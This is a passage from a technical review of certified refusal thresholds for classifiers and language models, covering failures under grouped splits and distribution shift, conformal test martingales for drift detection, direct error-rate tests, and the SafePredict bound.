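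Later work has also improved on the running average as a measure. *PromptShift-CRC* (2026), which tests a method for controlling the error rate of large pretrained models, places known boundaries in its streams and averages errors over only the first 150 steps after each one, or the first 50 for a smaller set of 817 questions. It also compares methods at the same average strictness, because a method can always lower its errors after a change by being stricter throughout. The paper corrects an earlier version of itself, after re-examination showed that a simple short window did as well as the proposed weighting and that single runs had concealed how much the results varied between random seeds. For the same reason, the Kocak plots warrant caution if each shows a single run.

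In the Kocak experiments the true label always arrives, which is another simplification. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) instead studies refusal when the system gets only partial feedback. With partial feedback, a system that recalibrates would have less to learn from after a change than the forest and the networks had.

Real drift is usually more gradual than these artificial changes. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) tests refusal in malware detection, where the programs to be classified evolve over time. The limits that users set during calibration, such as a refusal rate of at most 15%, did not fully hold as the drift grew. In an alternative setting, the thresholds were chosen to minimize refusals while keeping the F1 score (a measure that combines missed malware with false alarms) at 0.8 or more on the calibration data. Refusals then stayed below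 10% during deployment, but the F1 score of the accepted predictions fell as the system accepted more wrong ones. The paper advises users to treat the calibration values as a rough guide, because drift will probably push the system past them.

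## Evidence from unseen groups, degraded inputs and language models

A threshold can miss its target because the calibration sample was unlucky or because the data changed afterwards. The experiments with permuted labels could not cleanly separate these causes. Zhou and Wang separate them by splitting the same data in two ways. A random split puts examples from every group into both the calibration data and the test data. A grouped split calibrates on some groups and tests on the rest, as when a detector of AI-generated images is tested on images from a generator missing from its calibration data. The score and the rule for choosing the threshold stay the same, so extra failures in the grouped splits come from the grouping.

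### Random and grouped splits of the same data

Zhou and Wang first tested this on six synthetic groups. The groups differed in the share of examples that would be errors if accepted (from 5% to 45%), in how well the score separated errors from correct answers, and in how high the scores were overall. Each grouped split used three groups for calibration and the other three for testing. They ran 100 splits of each kind with δ = 10% and counted how often the accepted error rate on the test data exceeded the target.

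| Threshold | Target | Failures in random splits | Failures in grouped splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, binomial bound | 5% | 0% | 11% |
| Certified, binomial bound | 10% | 0% | 27% |
| Certified, binomial bound | 20% | 1% | 30% |
| Certified, betting bound | 10% | 0% | 16% |
| Certified, betting bound | 20% | 1% | 29% |
| Plug-in | 10% | 49% | 49% |

The betting bound is based on an imaginary gambler who bets that the error rate is lower than some value. The bound excludes that value if the gambler wins enough. Unlike the binomial bound, it also works for losses between 0 and 1.

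A certified threshold may fail in up to 10% of splits, so not every entry in the last column shows a broken guarantee. At the 5% target, the failure rates were 11% with the binomial bound and 9% with the betting bound, close to the 10% allowed. At the higher targets, the binomial bound failed far too often, with 95% confidence intervals for its failure rates starting at 19% and 21%. The betting bound's 16% failure rate at the 10% target is borderline, because a true failure rate of 10% would produce 16 or more failures in 100 splits about 4% of the time.

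The acceptance rate was little help in detecting the shift, because it barely changed. At the 10% target, the binomial threshold accepted 64% of test examples in random splits and 62% in grouped ones. These are averages over many splits, so the rate may have risen in some and fallen in others.

The plug-in threshold failed in 49% of random splits and 49% of grouped splits, probably because it leaves no margin. Random variation in the test error rate therefore pushes it over the target about half the time. This variation comes from sampling in a random split, but in a grouped split it comes mostly from whether the harder groups end up in the test data, which happens half the time if every division of the six groups is equally likely. The equal failure rates don't show that grouping is harmless, because its effect should appear in how far the error rate exceeds the target, which failure counts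 don't measure.

Grouped splits violate the exchangeability of individual examples because all examples from a group land on the same side of the split. This happens even when the groups are assigned at random. Random assignment keeps the groups themselves exchangeable and makes any single example equally likely to come from any group, whether it is in the calibration or test data. But the binomial bound treats hundreds of calibration examples as independent evidence about the test data, although they come from only three groups.

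### Failures on generated images and machine sounds

The first real-world dataset contained 800 real images and 100 fakes from each of seven image generators. The system either accepts an image as real or refuses to judge it, and an error is an accepted fake. Zhou and Wang calibrated on real images and fakes from four generators, then tested on real images and fakes from the other three. With the binomial bound, the failure rate rose from zero in random splits to 2% at a 10% target and 6% at a 20% target. Both rates are within the 10% that δ allows, so the certificate held on this measure.

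The share of fakes among the accepted images differed widely between generators. At the threshold certified for a 20% target, it was 0% to 2% for BigGAN and GLIDE but 23% to 30% for Midjourney and VQDM. Zhou and Wang then sorted 100 grouped splits by how many of the three hardest generators (VQDM, ADM and Stable Diffusion 1.5) were in the test data. The threshold never failed in splits with at most one of them, but it failed in 21% of the splits with two and in every split with all three. Midjourney is not on their list of the hardest generators, even though its fakes were often accepted.

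There are 35 ways to choose three generators out of seven. Of these, 22 include at most one of the three hardest, 12 include two, and one includes all three. If all the choices were equally likely, the overall failure rate would be

(12 × 21% + 1 × 100%) / 35 ≈ 10%,

which is just what δ permits. So a certificate can have an acceptable failure rate across all possible deployments and still be nearly certain to fail in one of them. A user who deploys the system where those three generators are popular gets no benefit from the deployments where it works.

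The second dataset had 200 clips of each of seven types of machine, half of them from faulty machines. An error here means that the system passes a faulty machine as normal. The scores were weak, rating a random faulty clip as more suspicious than a random normal one only 60% to 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The system refused almost every clip when thresholds were certified for error targets of up to 20%, so Zhou and Wang compared the splits at a target of 40%. For three of the four scores they tried, thresholds certified with the binomial bound failed in at most 2% of random splits but in 18% to 26% of grouped ones.

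Nearly all of these failures came from valves. With one of the scores, the threshold failed in 63% of the grouped splits that had valves in the test data and in none of the others. This supports the explanation from the image data that a few hard groups cause most of the failures. It is weaker evidence about the size of the problem in a useful system. A fault detector that is wrong about 40% of the machines it passes is of little use when passing all of them would be wrong about 50%. The certified thresholds also accepted under 1% of the clips in random splits with one of the scores.

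On both datasets, the plug-in threshold often failed even without any shift. Its error rate exceeded the target in 34% to 52% of random splits of the image data and in 20% to 68% of random splits of the machine-sound data. Its failure in a real deployment would therefore be weak evidence that the data were no longer exchangeable. The failure of a certified threshold would be stronger evidence, because certified thresholds failed in only 2 of 3,000 runs on random splits of the real data.

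### The cost of protecting the hardest group

As a simple remedy, Zhou and Wang also certified a separate threshold on each calibration group and applied the strictest one to all inputs. On the synthetic groups with a 10% target, this cut the binomial bound's failure rate in grouped splits from 27% to 1%, but it also cut the acceptance rate from 62% to 2%, so the system became safe mainly by refusing to answer. With a 20% target, the failure rate fell from 30% to 7% and the acceptance rate from 90% to 28%. On the generated images with a 40% target, the remedy removed every observed failure, but the acceptance rate fell from 70% to 3%.

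Most of this loss comes from having to certify each group on its own data. Each synthetic group had 200 calibration examples. The remedy gives each of the three groups a third of δ, divided among the 200 candidate thresholds. Even if a group's accepted examples contain no errors, the certificate requires 39 of them for a 20% target and 83 for a 10% target. In a group where 45% of the examples are errors, the 83 highest-scoring ones will rarely all be correct. That group's certificate fails or allows only a very strict threshold, and the system then applies the result to the easy groups too.

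More calibration data per group would reduce this drawback, but the remedy would still give no guarantee for a new group. In effect, it relies on the next group being no harder than the hardest one so far. The remedy also doesn't fix a rule that had no certificate to start with. When Zhou and Wang applied it to the plug-in threshold, the threshold still failed in 20% to 23% of the grouped splits.

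### Ranking errors on degraded images

A shift can also make the confidence score worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Rabanser and Papernot measure this by comparing a system with an ideal one that accepts all the correct predictions before any wrong ones. If the predictor's accuracy without refusals is a and the system accepts a fraction c of the inputs, the ideal accuracy among the answers is

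1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a.

The invented digit reader gets 880 of 1,000 images right when it answers everything. At a threshold of 0.5 it also accepts 880 images, so with an ideal score it would accept exactly the correct ones and be 100% accurate on them. The reader's actual accuracy on the accepted images is 92.5%, which is 7.5 points lower.

Rabanser and Papernot tracked this gap under several shifts. They sheared, rotated or moved points that form two interlocking half-moons, and used a version of CIFAR-10 with computer-generated corruptions at five levels of severity. For a natural shift, they tested a cancer detector on images from a hospital system that had not supplied its training data. The curve of accuracy against acceptance rate fell further below the ideal as the shift grew. They conclude that refusal no longer isolated the easy inputs.

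This evidence is about ranking, and even there it needs careful interpretation, because the gap can widen simply because the predictor makes more errors. Suppose a score ranks images at random, the system accepts half of them, and the predictor is right on 88% of all images. The ideal accuracy on the accepted half is 100% and the actual accuracy is 88%, so the gap is 12 points. If a corruption lowers the predictor's accuracy to 70%, the gap grows to 30 points, although the ranking was useless in both cases.

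Rabanser and Papernot compare accuracies at the same acceptance rate, which in general requires a different threshold after the shift. A deployed system keeps its threshold, so its acceptance rate can change. A wider gap therefore does not mean that a certificate failed or that the system missed its target. If a corruption raises every score by 0.2 without changing the predictions, the images stay in the same order and the gap at every acceptance rate is unchanged, but the system now accepts images that it used to refuse. If the corruption lowers every score instead, the system refuses more images, and the error rate on those it accepts will probably fall.

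### Video questions with fewer frames

In 2020, Kamath, Jia and Liang studied question answering with language models under domain shift. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, credits them with showing that refusal based on the model's output probabilities fails on questions from outside the original domain. Kamath and colleagues proposed a separate calibrator to decide when to answer.

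Ortiz's own experiment removed information from the input. He gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that accepts images and text, 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model saw 15 to 18 frames of each video in one condition and six in the other. It answered each question and reported its confidence from 0 to 1. The system returned the answer only if the confidence reached a threshold.

| | 15 to 18 frames | 6 frames |
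|---|---|---|
| Error rate with almost no refusals | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Acceptance rate at threshold 0.71 | 63.7% | 53.7% |
| Accepted error rate at threshold 0.71 | 9.4% | 9.3% |
| Median confidence | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Ortiz emphasises the last row, where the model lost about two thirds of its frames but its median confidence did not change and its mean confidence fell only from 0.832 to 0.804. He also asked the model to answer with a single letter and used the probability it assigned to its chosen option as the confidence score. The mean of that score rose slightly, from 0.870 to 0.876. He concludes that the model's confidence does not indicate when it lacks the knowledge to answer.

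But the accepted error rate did not rise. Confidence fell on enough questions for the system to refuse 30 more of them, and the answers it still gave were about as reliable as before. The result was similar at a lower threshold of 0.625, where the acceptance rate fell from 87.7% to 78.7% and the accepted error rate went from 17.9% to 18.2%. The samples are small, though. At the higher threshold, the system made 15 errors in the 161 answers it gave after the shift, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%.

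For refusal, confidence only has to fall as the chance of a right answer falls. Ortiz expects it to fall roughly in proportion to the number of frames, but many questions can be answered without the missing ones. With the single-letter prompt, accuracy went from 82.4% with all the frames to 81.3% with six, so a steady confidence score was nearly right. A harder test, in which the model saw only the first half of each video, supports his worry better. Accuracy fell to 77.3% but mean confidence fell only from 0.871 to 0.861, so the model's overconfidence grew from about 5 points to 9. These figures show that the score became less reliable, but they can't show a missed target, because they cover all the questions, without refusals, and Ortiz set no target and certified no threshold.

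### Language models that choose from a list

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested certified thresholds on language models that choose one option from a list, as a company might use them to route customer messages. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, on four tasks, then certified thresholds with δ = 10% on held-out questions from those tasks and from two others. The test questions came from nine shifted environments, including unfamiliar subjects, changed class frequencies and reworded options. With three training runs per model, this gives 27 tests for each method.

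The experiment compared three methods at a target error rate of 10%. Two use the same certification procedure with different confidence scores. One score is the probability of the most likely option, and the other comes from a small model trained to predict errors from several signals, including the margin between the top two options and the number of options. The third method builds a conformal prediction set and answers only if the set holds a single option.

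| Model | Method | Tests over the target | Mean accepted error rate | Mean acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Top probability, certified | 15 of 27 | 16.0% | 43.4% |
| 0.6 billion | Learned score, certified | 5 of 27 | 6.4% | 37.9% |
| 0.6 billion | Single-option conformal set | 14 of 27 | 24.5% | 53.6% |
| 4 billion | Top probability, certified | 5 of 27 | 7.7% | 55.5% |
| 4 billion | Learned score, certified | 3 of 27 | 4.8% | 55.8% |
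| 4 billion | Single-option conformal set | 9 of 27 | 12.1% | 73.8% |

Both scores were certified in the same way on the same calibration data, but for the smaller model, refusal based on top probability exceeded the target three times as often as refusal based on the learned score. Users therefore cannot tell from the certificate which score will hold up better under a shift. Saeed and colleagues suggest that the number of options explains the difference. The top probability is always at least 50% with two options but can be far lower with 77, even when the answer is right, so a single threshold does not suit both tasks. The conformal method guarantees only coverage, so its results are not the same kind of failure.

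These counts are not directly comparable with δ because the 27 tests for each method share the same questions and only three calibrated thresholds, so they are far from independent. A system that refuses everything also passes, because it makes no errors. In a separate experiment with simulated streams, the thresholds for the learned score refused every question about bank customers' requests and every question about the topics of financial news. Refusing was sensible, since even the most confident 5% of the smaller model's answers on those subjects were wrong 30% to 60% of the time. But a low average error rate can therefore include several environments in which the system answered nothing.

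The failures in the same streams were uneven. Saeed and colleagues ran 50 streams for each environment, and every stream began with 200 familiar questions before switching to that environment. After a switch to MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, the smaller model answered 18% of the questions and got 27% of those wrong. The larger model answered 67% and got 16% of those wrong, and it exceeded the 10% target in every stream. After a switch to news stories in which the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, the smaller model's error rate on the questions it answered was 5.4%. No stream exceeded the target, because the news stories were easier than the average calibration question.

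Changing only the wording of the options seems trivial, but it left the smaller model with an accepted error rate of 10.3%, and 60% of the streams exceeded the target. The average excess was tiny, but the threshold had left no margin for it. In another test, Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from the list, so every possible answer was wrong. The larger model, using the learned score and its certified threshold, still answered 83% of these questions. The researchers report this case separately from the 27 tests, but a real company could easily send its system a request that fits none of the listed categories.

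The information given with a question can also change. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated prediction sets on language models answering alone, with a coverage target of 90%. When they then showed the models unanimous wrong answers from other agents, the sets contained the right option only 74% of the time. This figure is conformal coverage, not the error rate among accepted answers.

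Most of the models in these experiments are small, and larger ones may behave differently. The larger Qwen3 model exceeded the target less often than the smaller one with all three methods. But it more readily answered the questions with no correct option, so greater size did not help with every kind of shift.

### Missed targets without a shift

Language models can also miss a target on data much like the calibration data. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) set plug-in thresholds on held-out questions for four models and three sets of general and medical questions. To compute one of their scores, semantic entropy, the system samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. If all the answers fall in one group, the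 entropy is zero and the system treats the answer as safe.

A model that repeats the same wrong answer every time also gets an entropy of zero. Phillips and colleagues found many such answers when a Qwen model answered trivia questions. An entropy threshold cannot separate these from correct answers that also have zero entropy. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy and 60 of those are wrong. A threshold must accept all 400 or none, and accepting them gives an error rate of 15%. If the remaining answers are less reliable, the system can meet a 5% target only by refusing everything.

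On biomedical questions, the error rate of the entropy-based systems using Ministral 8B stayed well above the strictest targets. Part of that excess may come from how Phillips and colleagues count refusals. When a system answers nothing, they measure its distance from the target using the model's error rate when it answers every question. A system that refuses everything because it cannot meet the target can therefore appear to miss it badly. They reduced the problem by adding a second score from a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether the answer is correct. This let the system distinguish between many answers with the same entropy.

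A better score or a certified threshold would remedy this kind of failure. Newer calibration data or a drift check would not help, because the data have not changed.

### How recent papers treat the assumption

Recent papers on refusal differ in how openly they discuss exchangeability. Saeed and colleagues state explicitly that their guarantee holds for a known environment if its calibration and test data are exchangeable. For unseen shifts, they say that no such guarantee is possible and report only how often the thresholds failed.

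Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, state the exchangeability assumption just as openly but treat it less carefully. They equate exchangeability with having the same distribution, but examples can share a distribution without being exchangeable, as with bundled mail. Their proof then treats the examples as independent draws.

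Dong and Shinnou's published algorithm also departs from the proof. The proof divides δ among all the candidate thresholds, but the algorithm gives each threshold the full δ, which they justify as fixed-sequence testing. That method tests thresholds in a fixed order and must stop at the first failure, as Saeed and colleagues do. The published algorithm continues past failures and keeps the last threshold that passes, which gives an unsafe threshold many chances to pass by luck.

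The method was tested on seven language models and two sets of questions, with each set randomly split into calibration and test data 100 times. With the binomial bound and a 10% target error rate, the average error rates among accepted answers were between 7.1% and 9.2%. These results show that the method works reasonably well when the data are exchangeable, but random splits do not test how well it works when a deployed model receives new kinds of questions.

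One of their results also shows a limit of the certificate that is unrelated to shift. At a 5% target, the algorithm found no acceptable threshold for Vicuna-13B in 86 of the 100 splits of a commonsense test. In the other 14, the error rate on accepted answers averaged 5.5%, above the target. This need not contradict the guarantee, which counts refusing everything as a success. When certificates are rare, the few that do appear can come mostly from lucky calibration samples, so a user who obtains one cannot assume that it has only a probability δ of being wrong.

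Zhou and Wang recommend that papers on certified refusal state their bound, their δ and how they split the data, and include a random-split control. If a system will be used on new groups, it should also be tested with a grouped split, because those groups are the most likely to break the certificate. The random-split control is still needed because, without it, a failure could come from either the bound or a mistake in the code.

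## Detecting that the data are no longer exchangeable

Random and grouped splits test a threshold before deployment. Once the system is running, the user needs to detect when new data stop resembling the calibration data. Exchangeability can help because it determines how each new example should rank among the earlier ones.

### Betting against exchangeability

A conformal test martingale is the running total of the money held by an imaginary gambler who bets that the data are not exchangeable. Vovk and colleagues build it in four steps.

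First, they give every example a test score. It can depend on the input, the true label and the model's prediction, and it doesn't have to be the confidence score used to decide refusals.

Second, they rank the newest example among all n examples so far and turn the rank into a p-value:

pₙ = (number of examples with a lower test score + u × number with the same score) / n.

The new example counts among those with the same score, and u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the hundredth image has the third-lowest score so far, its p-value lies between 0.02 and 0.03. When the data are exchangeable, each of the hundred images is equally likely to come last, so the last image is equally likely to have any rank and its p-value is uniform between 0 and 1. The p-values are also independent, even if the data are not.

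Third, the gambler bets against uniformity. A bet is a nonnegative function f(p) that averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1, and the gambler's stake is multiplied by f(p). For example, the bet f(p) = 1.5 − p increases the stake when p is below 0.5. It multiplies the stake by 1.48 if p = 0.02 and by 0.52 if p = 0.98. If the p-values are uniform, the expected multiplier is 1, so the game is fair.

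Fourth, the system raises an alarm when the stake has grown by a factor of 1/δ, which is 100 for δ = 1%. By Ville's inequality, a gambler in a fair game who cannot go into debt has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching that level, so the limit on false alarms holds however long the monitoring lasts. An ordinary significance test doesn't have this property. In a simulation from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021), a standard test that allows 10% false alarms soon exceeded that rate when it was repeated as data arrived.

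The choice of bet affects only how fast the stake grows after a change. Vovk and colleagues split the stake equally between betting on low p-values, betting on high ones and not betting, then move a little of it between the three at every step. Each bet can multiply the stake by at most 1.5, so the stake needs at least 12 examples to grow 100-fold.

### Red wine after white

Vovk and colleagues tested the method on 4,898 white and 1,599 red wines. Each wine has eleven measurements, such as sugar and alcohol, and a quality grade from 0 to 10. In one demonstration, they trained random forests on white wines and ran three martingales, first on other white wines and then on red ones. All three martingales rose sharply soon after the switch to red wines and reached about 10⁷⁰. If the user retrains when any of the three reaches 100, the probability of a false alarm is at most 3%.

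One experiment compared test scores by training on 1,000 white wines, then running the martingale on 1,000 more white wines followed by 1,000 red ones. It used an alarm level of 100 and was repeated 1,000 times.

| Test score | Median number of red wines until the alarm |
|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest training wine, ignoring the grade | 29 |
| Actual minus predicted grade, neural network | 55 |
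| Actual minus predicted grade, random forest | 70 |
| Size of the prediction error, random forest | 222 |
| Size of the prediction error, support vector regression | 720 |

One weakness of the martingale in a long stream is that new examples join the ranking, so examples from the new distribution gradually stop looking unusual. Suppose the test score is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and 80 of the first 1,000 answers are wrong. The next wrong answer then gets a p-value in the top 8% of the range. If 900 of the next 1,000 answers are wrong, a wrong answer's p-value can then fall anywhere in the top 49%, and the gambler wins much less. In one of the wine runs, the stake stopped growing after about 900 red wines.

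The other weakness is that the gambler loses money while the data remain exchangeable. In simulations of this case, the median stake after a million examples was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰ times the initial stake. At that rate, about 2% of the stake is left after 1,000 examples and a few billionths after 5,000. If the data changed at that point, the stake would have to grow by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁰, rather than 100, to raise the alarm.

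The classical CUSUM procedure avoids this by comparing the stake with its lowest earlier value, but its guarantee is different: with an alarm level of c, at least c examples pass on average before a false alarm, though one will eventually come. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) keep the original limit on false alarms by starting a new bet at every example and giving each bet a fixed share of the initial stake. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, their paper, proves that the standard martingale's delay can grow in proportion to the number of examples before the change, while their version's delay grows only with the logarithm of that number. In one simulation, their median delay was about 350 times shorter for the latest change point they tried. Their theory assumes independent draws before and after the change.

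### What a test can see

The fastest test on the wines did not use the grades. Such a test would be almost useless on the relabelled digits, because Kocak and colleagues shuffled the images and changed only their labels, so the images alone stay exchangeable. A martingale that uses only the images or their confidence scores therefore has a probability of at most δ of ever raising an alarm, even while 90% of the answers are wrong. A test score that uses the true label can detect this change.

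Labels for the refused images alone are also not enough, because they look the same as before if the labelling changes only for images that score above the threshold. Someone therefore has to check a random sample of the accepted answers. Relying on reported errors instead can mislead. For example, a post office that learns of errors only from complaints would see its apparent error rate rise whenever customers became more willing to complain, even if it made no more errors than before.

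The order of the sample also matters. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding test examples in shuffled batches so that irrelevant patterns don't affect the test. Without shuffling, bundled mail could raise an alarm even if the error rate hasn't changed.

### Unusual data and harmful data

An alarm from a conformal test martingale means that the proof of the calibration guarantee probably no longer applies. The error rate may not have risen, though, because a martingale that tests for shifts in both directions can also raise an alarm when the data become easier to classify, for example because handwriting gets neater.

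Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should warn only of harmful changes. Their method uses labels, which may arrive late, to compute a lower bound on the model's current error rate. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds the error rate on the original data by more than a chosen tolerance, after allowing for chance in the original estimate. The user can instead choose a fixed limit, such as a target error rate.

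In one test, a network trained on clean MNIST digits was given digits that had been blurred, shifted sideways or overlaid with a zigzag. The alarm was set to go off only if the network's error rate rose by 10 percentage points. By that standard, only the sideways shift was consistently harmful, although to a human it is arguably the mildest of the three changes. An exchangeability test on the images could have raised an alarm for all three.

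The error rate can also exceed its target while the data remain exchangeable. For example, a plug-in threshold may have a true error rate of 6% on accepted answers when the target is 5%. A direct test of the error rate will eventually detect the excess, but a conformal test martingale should raise an alarm only by chance, because it tests exchangeability. A user who cares about the target therefore needs the direct test. The martingale is still useful as an early warning, because a version that uses only the inputs needs no labels and can show when to start checking more answers.

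### How many labels a direct test needs

Suppose the user wants to test whether the accepted error rate is at most 5%, with a false-alarm probability of at most 1%. Each time someone checks an accepted answer, the gambler's stake is multiplied by

q/0.05 if the answer is wrong, and (1 − q)/0.95 if it is right,

where q is the error rate that the gambler expects after a change. If the true rate is exactly 5%, the expected multiplier is 1. If it is lower, the expected multiplier is below 1, so Ville's inequality still applies. An alarm at 100 times the initial stake therefore meets the 1% limit.

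When the gambler's guess is correct, the logarithm of the stake grows on average by

I(q) = q · ln(q/0.05) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/0.95)

per label, and no other bet grows faster. The alarm then takes about ln 100 / I(q) labels, counting from the change and starting with a fresh stake.

| Accepted error rate after the change | I(q) | Labels until the alarm | Wrong answers among them | Wrong answers beyond the 5% allowed |
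|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.376 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | 0.140 | 33 | 7 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.0207 | 223 | 22 | 11 |
| 6% | 0.00099 | 4,642 | 279 | 46 |

At a 90% error rate, each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 18, so two in a row are enough to raise the alarm. At 10%, a wrong answer only doubles the stake, and about thirteen right answers halve it again. When the excess error rate is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to raise the alarm and doubles the number of extra errors made by then. A small, lasting excess therefore causes more extra errors before detection than a sudden collapse.

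The table assumes that someone checks every accepted answer. If they check one in twenty, then at an error rate of 10%, about 4,460 answers pass before the alarm, and about 446 of them are wrong. Labels that arrive late add to the delay.

The gambler also has to guess q. A gambler who bets on a 90% error rate loses money when the true rate is 10%, and will probably never raise the alarm. Dividing the stake equally among five guesses solves this but requires moderately more labels. If one of the guesses is 10%, the share bet on it has to grow by a factor of 500 instead of 100, which takes about 301 labels instead of 223.

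A long period of low error before the change delays this test too. If the error rate is 4% for the first 1,000 labels, the bet on 10% loses so much that recovering takes about 1,170 extra labels after the change. The gambler therefore has to keep starting new bets here as well.

### Certifying the current error rate

A system that relies on an alarm keeps answering until there is enough evidence that its error rate is too high. The system in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps answering only while it can certify, from a random sample of labels in a recent window, that its error rate is low enough. Otherwise it hands inputs to a fallback, such as a human, and then returns to an older model or retrains.

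To bound the error rate among the inputs that a system accepts, one can divide an upper bound on the fraction of all inputs that it accepts and gets wrong by a lower bound on its acceptance rate. The sampling must be uniform within the time window being checked, but the data need not be exchangeable over time, because the resulting bound covers only examples that have already arrived.

The certified bound is loose because it uses Hoeffding's inequality and divides δ over every possible sample size and every time step. Suppose that 2,000 random labels at step 1,000 show an acceptance rate of 80% and an accepted error rate of 5%. With δ = 5%, the formula guarantees only that the accepted error rate is at most 18.6%. Some of this looseness is avoidable, because the acceptance rate can be calculated from all the system's decisions instead of estimated from a sample. If all 2,000 labels came from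 accepted answers, the same kind of bound would give 14.1%.

Lamaakal and colleagues report inconsistent results on tissue images from several hospitals, with a target error rate of 20%. They report that their system's error rate exceeded the target for 0 steps, compared with 14 for a fixed confidence threshold of 0.6 and 46 for a monitor that raised alarms but took no action. They also report that their system took 62 steps after a change to get back within the target, which by their own definitions means it exceeded the target for at least 62 steps. Until someone explains the discrepancy, these figures are weak evidence that the method works.

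Xu and Lu (2026), in *StreamLTT*, certify a fixed list of policies, such as confidence thresholds, on data that may be dependent and changing. For each decision, they take the expected loss given everything known just before the outcome, and average this over the stream. The observed average loss differs from that quantity only by surprises that average out to zero, whatever the dependence between examples. For losses between 0 and 1, a threshold with an observed average loss of R over N examples gets the p-value

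exp( −2N · (ε − R)² ), if R is below the limit ε.

A small p-value certifies the threshold, after a correction for the number of thresholds tested.

The method can be used here with Angelopoulos's loss, which assigns ε to each refusal, although none of the seven risks in their experiments divides errors by the number of answers given. In the digit example, with a target of 8%, four candidate thresholds and δ = 10%, certifying the threshold 0.7 takes about 1,500 images if its average loss stays at 0.045. Certifying the threshold 0.5, which has an average loss of 0.0756, takes about 95,000.

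On seven forecasting datasets with δ = 10%, a version that adapts to the variance wrongly certified at least one policy in 9.0% of runs. The riskiest policy it certified was on average 0.9 percentage points below the limit, compared with 3.0 points for the standard method. Xu and Lu attribute most of this gain to the new definition of risk, so the two methods do not certify quite the same thing. The adaptive version's guarantee also holds only approximately, and only for long streams.

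Without the exchangeability assumption, the certificate covers only the average risk over the stream already observed, so it can support the claim that a threshold has worked so far but not that it will keep working.

### After an alarm

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software package for these tests, treats the response to an alarm as a separate design choice. The safest immediate response is to refuse everything. This stops new errors and helps with the shortage of labels, because a human handles the inputs that the system would have answered.

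The user then has to decide which old data are still usable. In *Conformal changepoint localization*, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) estimate when the change happened. For every possible date, they split the data in two and test whether the ranks within each part look uniform. The dates that pass form a set that contains the true change point with a chosen probability. This guarantee requires the data to be exchangeable before the change and again after it, and the two parts to be independent. Gradual drift violates the exchangeability requirement. The method also assumes that a change occurred, so its answer is meaningless after a false alarm. Its guarantee applies to a dataset of fixed length, not to one that ends because an alarm went off.

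Vovk and colleagues suggest a less formal way to choose data for retraining, by running a martingale backwards from the newest example until it detects a change. A sliding window would also eventually discard the old data, but it would not show which past answers to distrust.

Recalibration can take much longer than detection. Priye and colleagues distinguish whether a certificate is valid from whether the available data can produce one. For a target of 5% and δ = 1%, certifying a single threshold fixed in advance requires at least 90 accepted examples from the new distribution, all of them correct. After the collapse to 90% errors, two labels are enough to raise the alarm, but the system has to refuse until someone has retrained the model and collected those 90 examples. The new certificate again depends on later data resembling those examples.

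Wrong answers given before the alarm stay wrong unless someone finds and corrects them. In the example where one answer in twenty is checked, there are 446 of these errors. The user can estimate the change point to decide how far back to look.

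## Bounding errors without assuming exchangeability

A system that relies on an alarm to detect a change in the data distribution has no error guarantee between the change and the alarm. SafePredict, the method Kocak and colleagues tested, has an error bound that holds for any sequence of data, including one with change points. The bound applies to the average error over the whole stream, so the current error rate can be far higher.

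### A competitor that always refuses

SafePredict comes from prediction with expert advice, a branch of online learning in which an algorithm combines several predictors, called experts, to do almost as well as the best of them. Kocak and colleagues use two experts. One is the base predictor, whose loss is 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. The other is a dummy that refuses every input and always has a loss of ε, the same loss Angelopoulos assigns to a refusal. An algorithm that does almost as well as the dummy has an average loss at most slightly above ε. Each refusal adds ε to both the algorithm's total loss and the dummy's, so subtracting the refusals from both leaves a limit on the error rate among the algorithm's answers.

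Let w be the probability that SafePredict answers the current input. At each step it does three things.

1. It passes on the base predictor's answer with probability w and refuses otherwise.
2. It receives the true label, even if it refused, and computes the base predictor's loss l.
3. It replaces w with

w · e^(−ηl) / ( w · e^(−ηl) + (1 − w) · e^(−ηε) ).

The learning rate η controls how strongly each result changes w. The rule is easier to follow in terms of the odds of answering, w/(1 − w), which it multiplies by e^(η(ε − l)). With a target of 8% and η = 0.1, a right prediction multiplies the odds by 1.008 and a wrong one by 0.912, so it takes 11.5 right predictions to offset one wrong one. After t steps,

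odds = starting odds × exp( η · (εt − errors so far) ).

The errors here are the base predictor's errors on all inputs, including those that SafePredict refused.

This rule does not use the input or its confidence score, so at any moment SafePredict is equally likely to answer an easy image and a hard one. The digit reader in the running example is wrong on 12% of all images. A threshold of 0.5 makes it usable by removing its worst answers, which SafePredict alone cannot do. With even starting odds and η = 0.1, SafePredict's probability of answering falls to about 0.0003 after 2,000 images.

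If the base predictor's long-run error rate is below the target, the expected number of refusals is finite, no matter how long the stream is. With the same settings and an error rate of 4%, the expected number is about 180.

### Why the bound needs no assumption about the data

Three quantities appear in the bound. T\* is the expected number of answers, which is the sum of w over all steps. V\* is the variance of that number, the sum of w(1 − w). The probability of refusing the first input is w_D. Then, for a target below 50% and the best choice of η,

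accepted error rate ≤ ε + 2(1 − ε) · √( V\* · ln(1/w_D) ) / T\*.

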